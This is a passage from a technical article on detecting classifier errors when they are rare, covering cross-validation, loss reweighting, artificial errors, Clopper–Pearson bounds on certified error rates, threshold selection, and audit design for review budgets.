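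The baseline should be MSP with a fitted temperature or, when there are three or more classes, normalised logits. Either should be tuned on the same labels as the detector. RED's gain would probably shrink towards zero as the number of errors did. If the gain grew instead, neither a lower error rate nor a change in MSP's ranking could explain it, and the result would support the RED developers' claim much more strongly than the charts do.

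## How can errors be caught when they are rare?

A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten mistakes on 10,000 labelled examples. A user needs mistakes like these to train a detector, choose its threshold and measure how many errors it misses. Using the same ten for all three tasks makes the detector look better than it is, so the user first has to find more errors.

### Held-out data and cross-validation

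Many networks make almost no mistakes on their training data, so a detector such as ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. Training the detector on labelled data that the classifier hasn't seen can help, but it helps least when errors are rarest. In tests by Corbière and colleagues, held-out data improved ConfidNet only on CIFAR-100, where the classifier made many errors on unseen images. At an error rate of 0.1%, collecting 1,000 errors takes about a million held-out examples.

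Dadalto and colleagues got more use out of the errors they had by repeating their experiment over ten random splits of the test set. Each error was used to fit the detector in some runs and to evaluate it in others. This makes the average result more stable, but each detector still learns from only some of the errors.

Cross-validation can collect errors from the whole training set. The user divides the set into, say, ten parts and trains ten networks, each on a different nine of the parts. Each network then classifies the part it hasn't seen. With 50,000 images and an error rate of 7%, this gives about 3,500 errors, compared with 350 from a held-out tenth, and the final classifier can still train on all the images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this works for estimating errors in general because the errors a model makes on examples left out of its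 training have approximately the same distribution as the final model's errors on new data.

However, the errors come from the ten temporary networks, not the classifier in use. *GeoQ* (2026), which learns to predict the errors of models that approximate scientific simulations, notes that using more parts gives each temporary model more training data. This makes the temporary models more accurate and closer to the final model, but the held-out examples in each part are less varied. GeoQ predicts numerical errors, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work for misclassifications.

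A detector can't simply pool internal features from all ten networks, because networks trained from different random starts arrange their features differently. It can pool their softmax outputs, since these refer to the same classes in every network. This approach also requires ten extra training runs.

Wrong labels are a problem with either source of errors. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) uses cross-validation to find them, marking examples whose label differs from the prediction of a classifier that wasn't trained on them. Errors for training a detector are collected by the same comparison, so mislabeled examples get collected too. Suppose a classifier is truly wrong on 100 of 100,000 examples and another 100 have wrong labels. Nearly all of the second group will look like errors, so about half of the collected "errors" will be correct predictions. Many of these will have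 high confidence, and a detector trained on them would learn to flag correct predictions as errors. Checking the 200 or so collected examples by hand takes little work.

### Giving errors more weight

Reweighting makes each known error count more during training, but it doesn't add information. If a prediction has a chance $r$ of being wrong and errors get weight $w$, an ideal detector trained with the log-loss outputs

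$$\frac{wr}{wr + 1 - r}.$$

This increases with $r$ for any weight, so changing the weight doesn't change the ranking. Any improvement has to come from making it easier for a real detector to learn.

Class-balanced weights improved the ImageNet detectors of Luo and colleagues, which accepted almost every prediction. For a vision transformer detecting the errors of a ResNet-50 with an error rate of 31%, the weights raised AUROC from 0.512 to 0.707. The gain was smaller when the classifier was another vision transformer, with an error rate of 16%. Even with the weights, that detector caught only 0.9% of errors at its default threshold, so the user would have had to choose a new threshold. The smaller gain is at most weak evidence that the weights help less when errors are rarer, because the classifiers differed too.

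It is also possible to reweight the training of the classifier itself. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, fine-tune a small model so that its confidence shows which inputs to pass to a larger one. Their loss, Gatekeeper, is

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{correct}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first part is the log-loss on correct predictions. The second measures how far the probabilities for wrong predictions are from an even spread over all classes, so reducing it lowers the model's confidence in its mistakes. A low $\alpha$ makes the model less confident, and a high one favours accuracy.

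Both parts are averages over all examples in a batch, including those that contribute zero. At an error rate of 0.1%, giving wrong and correct predictions equal total weight would require $\alpha = 0.001$. Each error would then count 999 times as much as a correct prediction, so one wrong label could do a lot of damage. If the model makes no mistakes on the fine-tuning data, the second part is zero and only the ordinary log-loss remains. Fine-tuning also changes the model's errors, as OpenMix does, which makes AUROC before and after hard to compare.

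### Making artificial errors

Researchers can also produce examples that resemble errors. Aigrain and Detyniecki pasted black squares onto digits, while OpenMix blends training images with outside images. Zhu and colleagues note that real misclassified examples would be the best training material, and that outside images are too different to replace them. As they made the blends more like the training images, OpenMix's gain over ordinary training first grew and then shrank. Even blending in random noise instead of outside images brought a notable gain, although real photographs worked better.

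A user who has to choose the mixture needs some natural errors to test it on, because a detector may learn to recognise the black squares or the blending in artificial errors and still miss ordinary mistakes.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes scanners that look for flaws in records of AI agents carrying out test tasks. The records available for development contained few clear violations, so the researchers changed task environments and prompts to produce more. They used these artificial violations only for development, so the results of the final evaluation refer to flaws that arose naturally.

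### Learning from correct examples

When errors are rare, some detectors learn from correct predictions and flag predictions that look unusual. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tests this idea on robots that learn tasks by imitation. Its system, FAIL-Detect, set its alarm thresholds without any examples of failure and detected failures with high accuracy. Learned scores separated successful from failed attempts better than post-hoc scores, which marked most attempts as successes. These results may not carry over to image classification, because a robot's failure unfolds over time and may lead it into unfamiliar situations, whereas a misclassified photograph can look entirely typical of the wrong class.

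For classifiers, CANARY and Gogulapati's ShiftGuard both measure distances to correctly classified examples. ShiftGuard used 931 of them to compute the average features of each class. The mean distance from a test image to the average of its predicted class was 0.71 for misclassified images and 0.56 for correctly classified ones. The distance alone had an AUROC of 0.822, but adding it to MSP and entropy made detection worse.

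Choosing how much weight to give the distance still requires errors. CANARY's average gains in AUROC were far too small to detect with ten errors, so a weight chosen from so few would be close to random. SIRC avoids this problem because it needs no labelled errors, while RED needs at least one.

### How many correct predictions prove a low error rate?

Once the detector is ready, the user has to choose a threshold and measure how many errors get through. Suppose the detector accepts the predictions on 500 labelled examples, and all 500 are correct. The true error rate among accepted predictions could still be 0.5%, because at that rate 500 predictions would contain no errors about 8% of the time. A true rate of 1% is much less plausible, because there would then be no errors only 0.7% of the time.

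The Clopper–Pearson bound makes this reasoning exact. With $m$ accepted examples and $k$ errors among them, the upper bound $U$ at 95% confidence is the error rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is exactly 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i} = 0.05.$$

If there are no errors, this reduces to $(1-U)^m = 0.05$. For 500 examples, $U$ is about 0.6%. To certify an error rate of at most 0.1%, the user needs

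$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = 2{,}994.2,$$

which means 2,995 accepted examples without a single error. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors among accepted examples | Accepted examples needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6,294 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

Only accepted examples count, so testing a detector that accepts 60% of predictions takes about 5,000 labelled examples in the best case. A single wrong label can look like a classifier error and raise the number of accepted examples needed from 2,995 to 4,742.

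The true error rate must also be well below the target for the test to have a good chance of success. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, there is only a 22% chance that 2,995 accepted examples will contain no errors. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

The 95% means that if the user repeated the procedure with new calibration samples, the bound would be too low at most 5% of the time. The bound applies to the average error rate on data from the same source, and doesn't give any single prediction a 99.9% chance of being right. It no longer applies if the camera, the patients or the mix of inputs changes.

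### Trying several thresholds

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) set out the usual aim for neural networks, which is to accept as many predictions as possible while meeting an error target at a given confidence level. But trying many thresholds and keeping the best weakens the guarantee. At 95% confidence, each threshold that actually misses the target has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a user tested 20 such thresholds, each on independent data, the chance of at least one passing could reach 64%. Thresholds tested on the same examples tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure is lower, but it may still be well above 5%. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans thresholds this way for a system that checks claims about left and right. It acknowledges that it has no overall guarantee and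 uses separate test data to measure how the chosen threshold performs.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two valid procedures. The first, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each one has to pass at 0.25%, and a 0.1% target then takes 5,989 accepted examples without an error. The second procedure chooses a threshold on one labelled set and checks it once on another. The check again takes 2,995 error-free examples, but choosing the threshold requires additional labelled examples. If the check fails, trying another threshold on the same data voids the guarantee.

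### What ShiftGuard could certify

Gogulapati used the Bonferroni correction to compare detectors when labelled data are scarce, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 as the classifier. He tested five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set, for a total of 315 rules. Each rule had to pass at a significance level of 0.05/315, or about 0.016%. The thresholds came from separate data, so the calibration labels did not influence which ones he tried.

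The table shows the share of the 10,000 test images that each score accepted under a certified 5% limit on the error rate:

| Score | AUROC | 1,000 calibration images | 500 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.923 | 84.8% | 80.4% | 70.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 84.8% | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 80.6% | 67.7% | none |
| Distance | 0.822 | 62.0% | none | none |

The scores that used feature distance lost the most when calibration images were scarce. To be certified with 250 images, a rule had to accept at least 171 of them without an error, or at least 220 with one. Among the 70% of test images ranked most reliable by each score, 0.6% of predictions were wrong with MSP and 1.6% with the three-signal score. At those rates, about 175 accepted calibration images (70% of 250) would contain one error on average with MSP and almost three with the three-signal score. The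 chance of no errors would be about 34% with MSP and 6% with the three-signal score, so MSP's certificate from 250 images probably also depended on some luck.

The certified rules were conservative. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, only 2.1% of the predictions accepted by MSP were wrong on the test set. Much of this gap comes from correcting for 315 rules, and a user with one score and a few thresholds could certify more coverage. Gogulapati also certified a limit of 10%, but that is a weak test of the detectors, because the classifier's error rate was only 7.1% with every prediction accepted.

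No amount of calibration data would have certified a 0.1% limit on the error rate at 50% coverage, because the half of the test predictions with the highest MSP contained 8 errors among 5,000, or 0.16%. More labels make the estimate of the error rate more precise but don't lower the rate itself.

Gogulapati, an independent researcher working alone, tested one network with one random seed on one data set. The two smaller calibration sets are the first 250 and 500 images of the largest, so the three aren't separate trials. He didn't test distorted images, and his distance ignores correlations between features. A better distance might do less harm or even help.

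### Spending 10,000 reviews

Many users have a limit on how many predictions they can review, rather than an error target. Suppose a classifier makes a million predictions, 1,000 of them wrong, and reviewers can check 10,000 predictions. They start with the ones to which the detector gives the lowest confidence scores.

The number of errors they find depends on the shape of the score distributions as well as on AUROC. If the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of errors found is

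$$R = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - z\right),$$

where $A$ is the AUROC, $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, and $z$ is the threshold, measured in standard deviations from the mean score of correct predictions. Checking the least trusted 1% puts $z$ at about 2.34.

| How reviewers choose | Errors found in 10,000 reviews | Errors missed | Reviews needed to find 800 errors |
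|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 990 | 800,000 |
| Detector with AUROC 0.90 | 300 | 700 | 166,000 |
| Detector with AUROC 0.95 | 490 | 510 | 70,000 |

Even with the better detector, about 95% of the reviewed predictions are correct and half of the errors remain. Still, reviewers find 49 times as many errors as they would by chance. A smaller improvement, from an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.909, would help them find only roughly 25 more errors. CANARY's largest average gain is about that size.

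Real detectors can depart from this model, so a user should measure the share of errors found at the actual budget. ShiftGuard shows that AUROC can be misleading here. Adding the feature distance mainly disturbed the ranking of confident predictions, so reviewers who checked the least trusted tenth of the test predictions would still have found 422 of the 708 errors, only three fewer than with MSP.

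People may not be able to review enough inputs to find 800 errors, but a second model might. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, the small model uses 20% as much computation as the large one. At that ratio, running the small model on a million inputs and passing 166,000 of them to the large model would use about 37% of the computation needed to run the large model on all of them. The large model would correct some of the 800 errors among the inputs it received, but if, as Rabanser and colleagues assume, the small model also makes every mistake the large one makes, some errors would remain. People could then concentrate on the inputs where the two models disagree, though they would miss errors where both models give the same wrong answer.

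### Counting the errors that nobody reviews

When a detector uses confidence, reviewers check the least confident predictions first. An error with an MSP of 0.99 is near the end of the list, so reviewers may not reach it even if they check more predictions. In ShiftGuard's test, reviewers could have checked half of all predictions and still missed eight errors.

Somebody has to check a random sample of the accepted predictions to estimate how many errors escape review. Without that estimate, the number of errors reviewers find is ambiguous. If they find 300 one month and 490 the next, the detector may have improved, or the classifier may have become worse. They may also find few errors because the classifier has started to make more of its mistakes with high confidence.

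Such an audit has to be large when errors are rare. With the weaker detector in the example, 700 errors remain among 990,000 accepted predictions, a rate of 0.07%. An audit of 1,000 predictions would find no errors about half the time. An audit of 10,000, which would take as many checks as the whole review budget, would find about seven. Finding seven would give a 95% interval of roughly 280 to 1,430 missed errors.

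If the team instead used 3,000 of its 10,000 checks for a random audit, the remaining 7,000 would find about 255 errors instead of 300. The audit would find about two more, but the team would also learn something about the roughly 740 errors that both miss. If the audit found no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound would put the error rate among accepted predictions at no more than 0.1%. The team can also combine audits from several months as long as the classifier and its inputs stay the same, and a year of audits would cover 36,000 predictions.

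The audit can sample some predictions at a higher rate than others. A team could check one in ten of the accepted predictions just above the threshold and one in a thousand of the rest, then count each error found ten or a thousand times in the estimate. This finds more errors for the same effort, but a single error found in the second group adds 1,000 to the estimated total. The sampling rate must stay above zero at every confidence level, even the highest.

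Audited predictions are also the best data for improving the detector later. If the team retrained it only on predictions that were reviewed because of their low scores, the new detector would have no examples of the errors the old one missed. Even a few confident errors from the audits would show where the old detector failed, provided the team held some of them out for testing.
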